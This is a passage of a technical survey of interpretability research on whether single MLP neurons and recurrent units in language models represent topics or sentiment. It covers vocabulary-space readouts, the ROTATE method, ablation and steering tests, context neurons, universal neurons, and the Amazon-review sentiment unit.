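If the score for "goal" is 0.3 and the neuron's activation is 5, the neuron directly adds about 1.5 to the logit of "goal", ignoring the rescaling. That multiplies the odds of "goal" against an unaffected token by about 4.5. Sorting the vocabulary by score shows which tokens the neuron promotes and suppresses most.

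*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a post describing about 20 hours of exploratory work on Gemma-2-2B, recommends these scores as a sanity check. A supposed Texas neuron should promote tokens related to Texas. If it doesn't, either the label is wrong or the neuron affects the output through later layers, which the scores leave out. The scores also leave out attention and how strongly the neuron fires.

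The sign of the activation also matters. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel does so through negative activations, which add a negative multiple of w_out. "John" should therefore be near the bottom of a list of scores for w_out, among the tokens that a positive activation would suppress.

Reading an early neuron this way assumes that its vector still means roughly the same thing by the last layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers.

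### Splitting a mixed list of tokens

The tokens a neuron promotes often have no obvious theme. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduced a method called ROTATE that splits a neuron's weights into groups of related words without running the model on any text. It uses kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers:

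kurtosis = mean of (z − m)⁴ / s⁴

Here z stands for the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary, m for their mean and s for their standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 100 tokens out of 100,000 have a score of 10 and the rest follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the kurtosis is about 11.

Neurons that promote one coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues compared such neurons, taken from earlier research, with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron's kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

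ROTATE looks for high-kurtosis vectors close to the neuron's own:

1. Start with one of the neuron's weight vectors, w. This can be a vector it reads with or the one it writes with.
2. Rotate w into a new vector v that minimises −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term rewards a few extreme scores, and the others penalise moving away from w. The constant λ sets the balance.
3. Record v as a "vocabulary channel", along with its highest-scoring tokens.
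4. Hide the tokens that stood out in v and repeat, for 50 rounds in all.

A neuron that responds to both football and tax law might give one channel with "striker" and "goalkeeper" and another with "taxable" and "deduction".

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two of Gemma-2-2B. To check the channels a neuron reads with, they had a language model describe each channel from its tokens and matching text, then write texts that fitted the description and texts that did not. The fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more for 58 to 71 per cent of ROTATE's channels in Llama and 46 to 47 per cent in Gemma. Features from sparse autoencoders reached at most 49 per cent in Llama and 37 per cent in Gemma, and the random baseline was 17 to 25 per cent.

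Removing one channel from a neuron's weights should remove only the behaviour that goes with it. If v has length 1, the new weights are

w − (w · v) v

For output vectors, the team removed one channel and inserted the resulting vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it receives. The removed channel's tokens became 87 to 90 per cent less frequent. Removing a different channel made them 14 to 24 per cent more frequent on average. The channels are therefore separable parts of the vector, but this test does not show how later layers use the vector on ordinary text.

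Fifty rounds will produce many channels for any neuron, so the number of channels does not measure how many concepts the neuron has. All of a neuron's output channels also contribute whenever it fires. If Shone and Dunlap are right that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, most of a neuron's output channels must be either related to one another or too weak to matter.

### Ablating the neuron

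Reading the weights shows what a neuron could do. To see what it does, the researcher runs the model on held-out texts about the topic and on other texts, fixes the neuron's activation at a reference value on every token, and measures how much the prediction error rises. On each token, this changes the residual stream by

(reference value − activation) × w_out

The simplest reference value is zero, which suits a ReLU neuron that is inactive on most text. But suppose a neuron's activation is about 2 on ordinary text and 3 on praise. Setting it to zero removes the baseline of about 2 that later layers receive on every token, so the error may rise on all text, including praise, for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Arora and colleagues warn that zero ablation can produce activations outside the model's normal range.

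Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average, perhaps 2.1 here, which removes only the variation between texts. The average should come from a broad corpus. If it came only from favourable reviews, it would be about 3, and ablation would barely change the neuron's activation on praise.

An average over all tokens can also hide an effect, because most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, as Tigges and colleagues found. For example, a neuron might fire strongly on only 2 per cent of tokens, with the model's error on those tokens being typical. If ablation raises the error on them by 5 per cent, the overall error rises by only 0.1 per cent. The effect on those tokens is therefore worth reporting separately.

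### Comparing with random neurons

Ablating almost any active neuron does some damage, so the effect needs a baseline. A suitable baseline is the effect of ablating random neurons from the same layer that have similar activation sizes on the same texts, excluding any that also scored well for the topic. The layer should match because a vector added early passes through more later layers, and the activation sizes should match because ablating a neuron that is nearly always at zero changes almost nothing. Matching on activation × length of w_out is better still, because the length of w_out varies between neurons.

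Suppose ablating a football neuron raises the error on football reports by 0.4 per cent. If ablating each of 200 matched neurons in turn raises it by 0.3 per cent on average, most of the effect would be expected from removing any equally active neuron. If the average is 0.03 per cent and no matched neuron exceeds 0.1 per cent, the model probably uses the football neuron on football reports. To show that this use is specific to football, one must also measure the effect on other texts.

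In the Gemma-2-2B experiments, the post's author ranked neurons by the difference in their activations between two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of a chosen logit. Adding these differences to the top 100 neurons shifted the logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. A large effect was likely, though, because the ranking already used the predicted effect on that logit. If the random neurons were not matched for how much their activations differed, that would also have widened the gap between the two results. A fairer test of a topic neuron is to choose it by its selectivity and then measure its effect.

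### When ablation changes little

Changing the neuron's activation can have little effect on the model's predictions because the model doesn't use the neuron, because other neurons carry the same information, or because the test tokens were poorly chosen. Many tokens in a football report, such as "of" after "because", are easy to predict without knowing the topic. The test therefore needs to include tokens whose prediction depends on the topic.

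To look for redundancy, the researcher can ablate all the high-scoring neurons for the topic together and compare the result with matched random groups of the same size. In the film example, ablating each neuron alone lowers the probability of "great" by 1.8 points, but ablating both lowers it by 50 points. A joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects is a sign of redundancy. A small joint effect doesn't prove that the neurons are unused, because the search may have missed another neuron that has the same function.

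Another option is to ablate everything except the chosen neurons. Arora and colleagues combined the two approaches. Let m be some measure of the model's behaviour. They calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the chosen neurons − m with none) / (m with all − m with none)

completeness = (m without the chosen neurons − m with none) / (m with all − m with none)

Faithfulness should be close to 1. Completeness, despite its name, should be close to 0, meaning that little of the behaviour remains without the chosen neurons. Redundancy makes both values high. For example, if either of two neurons is enough to trigger a later step, keeping only one of them gives a faithfulness of 1, and removing only that one gives a completeness of 1.

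Arora and colleagues applied these measures to subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers" with "like" rather than "likes", and m was the difference between the two logits. For each of four sentence patterns, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. They ranked the neurons by multiplying the difference in activation within a pair by a gradient from a linear approximation of the model, then mean-ablated those they had not chosen.

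About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, where the same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two. With an older ranking method, sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the layer's output.

The result supports using neurons as units of analysis, but because the task is grammatical, it does not show that small sets of neurons represent topics or sentiments. Researchers could run the same test for sentiment on Du and colleagues' paired texts, with m as the difference between the logits of a favourable word and an unfavourable one.

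### Changing the activation

Steering makes the opposite change by raising the neuron's activation. If doing this to a football neuron on neutral text makes the model write about football, the neuron's output vector, w_out, can produce the topic. Researchers can fix the activation at a high value, multiply it by a constant, or add a multiple of w_out directly to the residual stream.

In 2020, Suau and colleagues took the units in GPT-2 Large with the highest average precision for a concept and held each at a value typical of sentences containing that concept, whatever the actual text. With 40 bird units fixed and the prompt "Once upon a time", the model wrote about treasures and a horse. With 60 it mentioned house sparrows, and with 80 "chicken-like air wings". With 200, less than 0.05 per cent of the units searched, it mostly repeated the word "bird".

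They explained this with a formula:

p(text | concept) ∝ p(concept | text) × p(text)

Fixing more units strengthens the first factor on the right until the second, which keeps the text plausible, has little influence. Using each unit's maximum over a sentence may also have contributed, because a unit that normally peaks on one word was held near its peak on every word.

Individual samples like these are easy to cherry-pick. *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021), a later version of the work, includes a more systematic test. The team used 1,037 prompts that mentioned occupations and fixed the activations of units for "woman" or "man" until "she" and "he" were equally likely to follow. The median number of units needed was 15 in a model with 345 million parameters. Both studies included attention units, so neither result is about MLP neurons alone.

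Arora and colleagues multiplied activations instead. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then selected 23 with clear descriptions and put them in six groups. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the sixth group, whose descriptions related to states in general, did not alter the top answer, so steering gave no evidence that the answer depended on those neurons, even though their descriptions fitted the question.

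One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. The team varied its activation from zero to twice the normal value across 50 such questions, and in most cases this changed the top answer from the capital to the name of the state. Multiplying activations is less useful for testing topic neurons, because a neuron whose activation is zero on neutral text stays at zero.

The effect of steering also depends on the size of the change. For one neuron in the Gemma-2-2B experiments, raising the activation by 0.25 to 2 made "Austin" slightly more likely relative to "the". Ablating the neuron, or changing its activation by a large amount in either direction, made "Austin" less likely relative to "the". A test with only one very large change would therefore have given the wrong sign. A safer test uses several strengths within the neuron's normal range and compares each with equally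 large changes along the output vectors of random neurons from the same layer.

### Pushing every neuron in a model

The *Neuron Persona Library* shows what very strong pushes do. For each neuron in Qwen3-8B, its creators added

push = ± α × r × w_out / (length of w_out)

to the residual stream after the neuron's layer, and asked "Who are you?". Here r is the median length of the residual stream at that layer, and α starts at 1.25. At that setting, the push is longer than the typical vector it is added to. If the reply was incoherent, they tried again with α at 1, 0.75 and then 0.5.

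In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9 per cent, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. When the creators pushed one neuron in layer 7 upward, the model answered, "I am a smallpox virus." Replies like this suggest which output vectors to examine for a topic. They are weak evidence about what the neurons normally do, because the push starts at the same size for every neuron in a layer, whether its usual activation is large or close to zero. Repeating the procedure with random vectors of the same length would show how many of the personas depend on the particular neuron.

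The library has other reported limits. It uses only one question, and a neuron may act differently on others. Claude Haiku assigned all the labels, and no human has checked them. When a neuron is pushed strongly, about a third of replies change if the only difference is which prompts are grouped together for processing. In a rerun of 580 clear personas with three such groupings, 536 appeared again.

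### Neurons as detectors and as steering vectors

For some purposes, a neuron only needs to work as a tool. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons in open models as detectors of harmful text and as steering vectors, without training anything. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using their top-activating passages, automatic descriptions and a readout of what their output vectors promote.

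The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A researcher who already has labelled texts about football or praise will therefore probably detect them better with a trained classifier. Neurons are more useful when there are no labels, or when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

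The neurons' output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did. This is stronger evidence that the vectors can influence what the model writes than that the model normally relies on those neurons. Only ablation can test that reliance. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

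## What has been found for topics

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues published the fullest early search for neurons that respond to one kind of text. They trained sparse probes on seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. The probes tested for more than 100 properties, including verb tenses, programming languages and people's occupations. The clearest single-neuron results were for context neurons, which fire on most tokens of one kind of text and rarely on others.

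### Context neurons

The main examples are a neuron for French, one for the programming language Go and one for US patent documents. Another 21 cover further languages, programming languages and sources of text.

The Go neuron in a one-billion-parameter model is active on the word "return" only in Go code, though many programming languages use that word. The token is the same in every language, so the neuron must be responding to the surrounding text. Go functions often return a result and an error together, separated by a comma, while a C or Java function returns one value and the line ends with a semicolon. A context neuron that distinguishes these cases could help later layers predict the right punctuation.

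Gurnee and colleagues found this example by averaging the neuron's activation on each token separately for each programming language, then looking for the tokens whose averages differed most between languages. The same comparison would work for topics. A football neuron should be much more active on "pitch" in a match report than in an article about singing, while a neuron for the word "pitch" should be about equally active in both.

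They then fixed each neuron at zero. Prediction error rose clearly in the neuron's own context and hardly at all in the others. The increases mentioned earlier, 8 per cent in the smallest model and 0.2 per cent in the largest, come from this experiment. The 8 per cent figure is for French. The 0.2 per cent figure probably is not, because the paper's examples from the largest model are neurons for sources of text, such as patents, so the two figures may differ in context as well as in model size.

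The effect was 40 times smaller in the largest model than in the smallest, which has 43 times fewer neurons. This is roughly consistent with each neuron's influence shrinking in proportion to the total number of neurons, but two data points are not enough to establish a rule.

### From athletes to sports

Gurnee and colleagues searched for athlete neurons using 5,000 passages, each ending with the name of an athlete in American football, association football, baseball, basketball or ice hockey. For each sport, they found a neuron that fired mainly on its athletes' surnames. The negative examples were athletes from the other four sports, so a neuron could score well by responding to the names, the sport, or anything else that separates the five groups.

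Four of the five were the general sport neurons described earlier, and the "hockey" neuron was the one that responded to Canada. Canada produces a large share of professional ice hockey players, so a Canada neuron distinguishes hockey well within this set of passages. Testing it on passages about Canadian politicians would have revealed the mistake.

The sport neurons are the closest thing in the study to topic neurons, but there is no evidence that the model relies on them, and the paper reports no ablation test for them. The team did ablate similar neurons, for people's gender, occupation and whether they are alive, and asked the model to classify people. Ablating single neurons had very little effect, either because earlier layers had already computed the information or because other neurons also encoded it.

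### Finer neurons in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues also compared how many neurons a probe needed in each of the seven models. Probes for programming languages and facts about people tended to need fewer neurons in larger models. Probes for parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number at every size. For some of the simplest properties of the text, probes seemed to need the fewest neurons in the smallest models.

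They suggest two processes. First, larger models can represent rarer properties, because training favours the properties that reduce prediction error most and a small model has the capacity for fewer of them. A large model might therefore have a neuron for curling when a small one has none. Second, a neuron for a broad topic may split into narrower ones, so that a larger model has separate neurons for football, tennis and hockey where a small model has one for sport.

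Splitting a topic across several neurons can make it look less well represented in the larger model. Suppose a neuron in the larger model fires on all football texts and nothing else, and football makes up 40 per cent of the sports texts. As a sport detector, this neuron has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. A general sport neuron in a small model, with precision and recall of 0.8, has an F1 of 0.80. Comparing the best single "sport" neuron in each model would therefore favour the small model, even if the larger model's neurons together covered every sport without error.

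The scores are consistent with splitting, but the study did not follow any neuron as it split. Its example of a neuron for capital letters that divides according to the reason for the capitals is hypothetical. Gurnee and colleagues propose that later work test for splitting directly by predicting a coarse neuron's activation from the summed activations of a few finer ones.

### How much of this is topic?

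Very few of the labels in the study describe what a text is about. Apart from the five sports, the closest are the nine sources, which include court opinions and abstracts of medical papers. The source labels mix subject with style, so a neuron that responds to medical abstracts may be responding to either.

The code neurons show that a neuron can respond to a context without responding to a topic. Many of them do not fire on comments, the notes in ordinary language that programmers write inside their code. A comment about a sorting routine has the same subject as the code below it, so a neuron that fires on the code but not on the comment is responding to the form of the text rather than its subject.

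Researchers often label texts by language, format or source because those labels come with the file, whereas labeling texts by subject requires someone to judge each one. At least five studies since 2024 have looked for neurons tied to subjects such as politics, medicine and law, but their results are mostly about large sets of neurons.

*MMNeuron* (2024), which studies a model that takes both images and text, comes closest to measuring selectivity. It applies Tang and colleagues' entropy score to five domains instead of languages and selects the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. This cutoff would select some neurons even if none were selective. Each domain may also have its own type of image, so some of the selected neurons could be responding to how the images look rather than to the topic.

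*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) looked for the neurons that matter when a model answers questions in different fields and languages. The neurons for different fields overlapped more than those for different languages, and the overlap was greatest between related fields such as geography and biology. This overlap may be why the most selective context neurons are for languages, since a passage is usually in one language but can be about both geography and biology.

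*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) classed about 4.35 per cent of the neurons in four models as generally political and 0.65 per cent as specific to one political topic. In a model with 458,752 neurons, those shares would be about 20,000 and 3,000 neurons. The study is about the political stance of a model's answers, so these neurons may not be the ones that fire on political text.

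Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied law and medicine in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, using seven models and seven benchmarks, three of them legal. They scored each unit by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the probability of the right answer, then set the top-scoring 0.5 per cent to zero. In Gemma 3 12B, this reduced accuracy on medical questions from 61 to 0.2 per cent, while zeroing the same number of random units reduced it to 58 per cent. The units seem to include some from attention, since 0.5 per cent of them in Qwen3-8B is 5,529, whereas 0.5 per cent of the MLP neurons alone would be 2,212.

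A fall that steep cannot come from lost medical knowledge alone, because a model that knew no medicine would still guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. On a two-option test of physical common sense, accuracy fell from 82 to 1.4 per cent, when guessing would give 50. The selected units must include some that the model needs to produce any valid answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 units selected for each benchmark were shared by all seven benchmarks. When Onami and colleagues excluded these shared units, removing the remaining units selected for a task harmed only that task.

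Even then, units that seem selective for a "task" could be responding to the layout of a benchmark's questions. The better evidence for selectivity by subject is that the three legal benchmarks shared relatively many units and their scores tended to fall together, although they cover Chinese, US and Swiss law and are not all in the same language.

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) is mainly about abstract patterns such as the tipping point, but it includes the most direct test of whether silencing neurons can stop a model from recognising a topic. Nordfors asked Qwen3.8-27B to name the pattern and the subject of a passage, then silenced a set of neurons and asked again. Each set contained 40,000 to 53,000 of the model's 1.1 million neurons. With the ecology set silenced, the model described a passage on collapsing ecosystems as biophysics and took "species"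 to stand for "particles", though it still recognised the pattern of sudden change at a threshold. With the tipping-point set silenced, it recognised the subject but not the pattern. Silencing a similar number of random neurons changed the answers little.

With the politics set silenced, the model treated a passage about legislative gridlock as being about the physics of glass. The passage compares the legislature to a pile of grains throughout, so it already contained some physics, and the result is less impressive than it sounds. The paper presents selected demonstrations, not a success rate over many texts, and does not describe how Nordfors found the sets. It reports that the topic sets respond about equally to translations of the same text, so they are unlikely to depend on particular words. It also reports that very few neurons serve only one topic.

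There is reasonable evidence that some sets of neurons matter more for one subject than for others. Far fewer studies have tested a single MLP neuron on passages labelled by subject, with the format held fixed. A medicine neuron, for example, should fire on a journal abstract, a news story and a forum post about the same illness, but not on the same three kinds of text about tax. Haider and colleagues' experiments with news categories had suitable labels, but they used coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons.

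### Do the same neurons appear in other training runs?

A topic neuron found in one model could be an accident of how that model's training happened to start. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* tested this in 2024 with five copies of GPT-2 that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The team ran all five on 100 million tokens and compared every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four:

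excess correlation = average over the other copies of (highest correlation with any neuron − highest correlation with any random mixture of neurons)

The second term is a baseline for how well a neuron would match if individual neurons were no different from random mixtures of neurons. If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 and the best random mixtures average 0.25, the excess is 0.55. The paper counts a neuron as universal if its excess is above 0.5, though it acknowledges that there is no principled threshold.

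In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) counted as universal. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and about 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small. The universal neurons usually had negative inputs and occasionally very high ones, as one would expect of neurons that respond only to a particular kind of text.

Some neurons respond to the subject of a text. One fires in medical contexts, such as PubMed abstracts, but not in other text. Others fire most strongly on places in Canada, Japan or Latin America, so a Canada neuron seems to have appeared in GPT-2 as well as in Pythia. The paper also shows 30 more context neurons, but many of these fire on any text that is not in English, which has more to do with language than with topic. The researchers used the sources of the texts and hand-labelled topics to find subject neurons, and they expected to have missed many.

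Two copies can represent the same topic without having matching neurons, so the low percentage does not mean that topics rarely recur. For example, if one copy has a single football neuron and another has separate neurons for players and stadiums, none of the three may pass the threshold. The study varied only the starting weights. Changing the training data or the architecture would probably reduce the number of matches.

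### Topic neurons in the first layer of GPT-2

The searches described so far require a labelled set or a large corpus. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of context neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small using only the model's weights and a single text. The method works because some first-layer attention heads take a broad average of information from earlier tokens, which the neurons then receive as input.

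In the first layer, a head's input at each position is just a vector for the token plus a vector for the position. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Split the attention that an earlier token receives into a factor for its position and a factor for the token itself. The split is approximate, but it typically puts only about 5 per cent of the attention in the wrong place.
2. Pick heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which tokens they see. Gibson used six.
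3. Deal with the division. A head's attention must add up to 1, so it divides each token's share by a total over all tokens, which means that the effect of one word depends on every other word. In a broad head, that total is an average over many tokens and changes little from one text to another. A value measured on one "calibration text" can therefore stand in for the rest.
4. Multiply through the weights to get a fixed number for each pair of token and neuron, namely how much that token, anywhere in the recent text, raises or lowers the neuron's input.

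The six heads' total contribution to the neuron's input is then

contribution = sum over the text of (position weight × effect of the token)

Suppose a 100-token passage gives every token a position weight of 0.01. For an astronomy neuron, "Jupiter" might have an effect of 8, "telescope" 6 and every other word −0.1. One mention of "Jupiter" alone gives 0.08 − 0.099, or about −0.02, so the neuron barely responds. Five mentions of each word give 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.61. This neuron differs from one that responds to a word because no single word is enough to activate it.

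Because the effects come from the weights, they can be calculated for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, including those absent from the calibration text. Gibson kept neurons on which at least 20 tokens had a large effect and listed the tokens with the largest effects. The list for neuron 508 includes "Jupiter", "telescope", "galaxies" and "Hubble". Other lists suggest neurons for medical research, Christianity, police work, US politics and elections. Neuron 704 separates British from American English. Its input is raised by "colour", "Labour" and "NHS" and lowered by "color", "GOP" and "baseball".

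These are probably the most convincing examples of single neurons for everyday subjects, but their names may be inaccurate. A language model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the names from the lists of tokens, with instructions to leave out neurons whose lists looked like nonsense. Nobody scored the neurons on texts labelled by subject. Some lists also mix subject with style. The "sports fandom" neuron has "quarterback", "coach" and "ESPN", but also "gonna", "crazy" and many swear words, so it might fire on excited forum posts about any subject. At least five neurons have labels related to programming, which suggests that they are either redundant or differ in ways the labels don't capture.

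Across 1,000 web texts, the approximation's median correlation with the true contribution of the six heads was 0.95. It is less accurate on texts with an unusual number of common words such as "the" and "of". For the Bible, it consistently underestimated the contribution to a religion neuron. It leaves out the other attention heads and fixes the current token as "the", so it predicts only part of a neuron's activation.

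A first-layer average is a crude summary. It accounts for how far back each word is but otherwise ignores word order, and it treats "Jupiter" the planet and "Jupiter" the god as the same token. Extending the method to later layers would be harder because their inputs already mix information from many tokens. Most newer models pose another difficulty because they encode position by rotating vectors (RoPE), which makes the effects of position and token harder to separate.

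### Neurons as a topic model

*Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models* (Lim and Lauw, 2023) applies a method from the older field of topic modelling to the neurons of GPT-2. A topic model sorts a collection of documents into themes and represents each theme by a list of words, such as "price, demand, market, consumers". In neural topic models, each list contains the words that one hidden unit promotes most. Lim and Lauw made lists from GPT-2's neurons in the same way, but allowed each neuron several lists.

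For each neuron, they took the tokens it promotes most, linked words that tend to occur together in Wikipedia, and searched each cluster for the ten words that fit together best. Their measure of fit for two words is normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log( P(both) / (P(first) × P(second)) ) / −log P(both)

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 1 if two words only ever occur together and 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts. If each word appears in 1 per cent of passages, their NPMI is about 0.74 when they appear together in 0.5 per cent of passages and about 0.08 when they appear together in 0.02 per cent. A list's coherence is the average NPMI of all its word pairs. Earlier work by the same researchers found a correlation of 0.66 between this score and human judgements.

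An algorithm that searches hundreds of words for ten that go together will usually find some, so Lim and Lauw also ran it on random selections of tokens. The table gives results for MLP neurons, with each neuron's output passed through all the later layers before the tokens are read off.

| Model | Topics per neuron | Coherence of the best topic | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6.8 | 0.202 | 0.130 |
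| GPT-2 XL | 10.9 | 0.232 | 0.127 |
| Random tokens (GPT-2 vocabulary) | 5.8 | 0.145 | 0.064 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7.0 | 0.128 | 0.031 |
| LLaMA 13B | 7.4 | 0.122 | 0.039 |
| Random tokens (LLaMA vocabulary) | 4.9 | 0.099 | 0.038 |

GPT-2's topics are clearly more coherent than chance. The number of topics is much weaker evidence that a neuron has several meanings, because random tokens also yield almost six topics. For one neuron in GPT-2 Small, the best list, about wholesale prices and markets, scores 0.197. The sixth list, which includes "slip", "run", "hands" and "ball", scores 0.069, about the same as an average list from random tokens.

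For LLaMA, only the best topic per neuron beats chance, and by a small margin. Lim and Lauw suggest that larger models may spread each theme over more neurons. The method may also explain the weak result. LLaMA's vocabulary consists largely of pieces of words, so Lim and Lauw had to reassemble whole words from the pieces a neuron promotes, and some of those words may have formed by coincidence.

The scores describe what a neuron adds to the model's prediction, not which text activates it. Lim and Lauw also ran GPT-2 on newsgroup posts, news stories and scientific papers, and found that the topics of the most active units were about as coherent as those from dedicated topic models. But those units were coordinates of the residual stream, so the test does not show whether the MLP neurons that promote words about markets also fire on text about markets.

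## What has been found for sentiment

The sentiment neuron was found in a recurrent network, not a transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model learned to predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, without star ratings or any other labels.

A recurrent network of this kind has no attention, so it cannot look back at earlier text. Whatever it needs to remember has to fit into a fixed list of numbers that it updates at every step. This model was a type of LSTM (long short-term memory) with 4,096 of these numbers, or units, in a single layer. Each unit changes roughly like this:

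new value = keep × old value + write × candidate

At every byte, the network computes new "keep", "write" and "candidate" values for each unit. A unit that tracks sentiment can hold its value through neutral text, with "keep" near 1 and "write" near 0, and then change sharply at a word like "horrendous". An MLP neuron has no such memory and depends on attention for information about earlier text.

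### One unit in a recurrent network

Radford and colleagues ran the model on labelled reviews, recorded the values of all 4,096 units after the last byte of each review, and trained a logistic-regression classifier on them. With an L1 penalty on its weights, the classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and one stood out. On IMDB film reviews, that unit's final values formed two well-separated peaks, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones.

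A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The team concluded that the unit's value held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

They also steered the model by holding the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. At 1, it wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, lines such as "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, including one that began "Great little item." The evidence is a handful of random samples for each setting, with no success rate.

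The model did less well on text unlike its training data. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, a classifier using all the model's units was 95.22 per cent accurate, slightly below the 95.64 per cent of a classifier that used only words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues suggested that a model trained on product reviews had learned little about what matters in a restaurant, such as hospitality and atmosphere.

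### How much the unit carried

Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that one unit held nearly all the information. Using the original model's weights, they trained classifiers on all the units, on all but the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the percentage of texts each classifier labeled correctly.

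| Units available to the classifier | Film-review sentences (SST) | Short film reviews | Product reviews | Full-length film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 91.8 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, so the other units must contain nearly all the same information. The accuracy gap between the sentiment unit alone and all units together was about 3 points on the three sets of short texts, larger than on the IMDB reviews that had made the unit famous. Some other single units were nearly as accurate. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers for SST, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone.

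Sentiment was available from many units but concentrated in this one, which alone nearly matched a classifier with adjustable weights on 100 random units. When the researchers retrained the language model, they again found one strongly predictive unit, so the first was not an accident of one training run. The new unit's sign was reversed, as it had been in an earlier reproduction by Nvidia.

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, but the language model still used it while reading, so the experiment does not show that the model could work without it. At each byte, every unit's new value depends partly on the other units' values at the previous byte. The remaining 4,095 units may therefore have contained sentiment partly because the sentiment unit influenced them. Testing that would require holding the sentiment unit at a constant value inside the network.

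The units' final values also depend heavily on how a text ends. Adding the word "Wonderful" to every SST test sentence reduced the accuracy of a classifier that used all the units' final values from 91.8 to 52.2 per cent, about the same as calling every sentence favourable. A classifier that used each unit's mean over the text was slightly less accurate on unaltered sentences, at 88.0 per cent, but the extra word did not reduce its accuracy. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word barely affected accuracy, but ten reduced accuracy with the final values to 50.3 per cent.

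### Skill neurons in RoBERTa

The closest result for a transformer comes from Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. They placed artificial tokens called soft prompts before each text given to RoBERTa, and trained only the vectors for those tokens, leaving the model's weights fixed. They then read the MLP neurons, after the activation function, at these tokens rather than at the words of the text. Every position in RoBERTa can attend to the whole text, so a token at the start can collect information about the sentence after it.

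The search had four steps:

1. Train the soft prompts until the model gives the right label for as many texts as possible.
2. For each neuron and each prompt token, calculate the average activation over the training texts.
3. Predict "favourable" when the activation is above that average (or below it, if that works better), and measure accuracy on other texts.
4. Keep each neuron's best prompt token, and average its accuracy over five separate rounds of prompt training.

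On SST-2, the version of SST with only favourable and unfavourable sentences, the best neuron was 91.6 per cent accurate, compared with 91.8 per cent for the whole model with the same kind of prompts. On IMDB the figures were 92.0 and 91.6 per cent. The method also found neurons that separated two topics with about 99 per cent accuracy. On tweets that could be favourable, unfavourable or neutral, a classifier that combined the best neurons for the separate distinctions reached only 56 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the whole model. A neuron that separates favourable from unfavourable text may not distinguish either from neutral text.

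A neuron that only detected words like "great" could have scored well on SST-2, so Wang and colleagues listed the words most closely associated with the top neuron. They used two measures: the similarity between a word's vector and the neuron's weights, and the neuron's average activation on the word. They concluded that the words conveyed no sentiment. This is true of the words at the top of the lists, such as "village", "starters" and the fragment "ITIES", but less true of those at the bottom, which include "sham", "bogus" and "unnatural" on one list and "repression", "illegal" and "abusers" on the other. The neuron clearly doesn't just detect film critics' adjectives, but its lowest scores seem to have some connection with unfavourable words.

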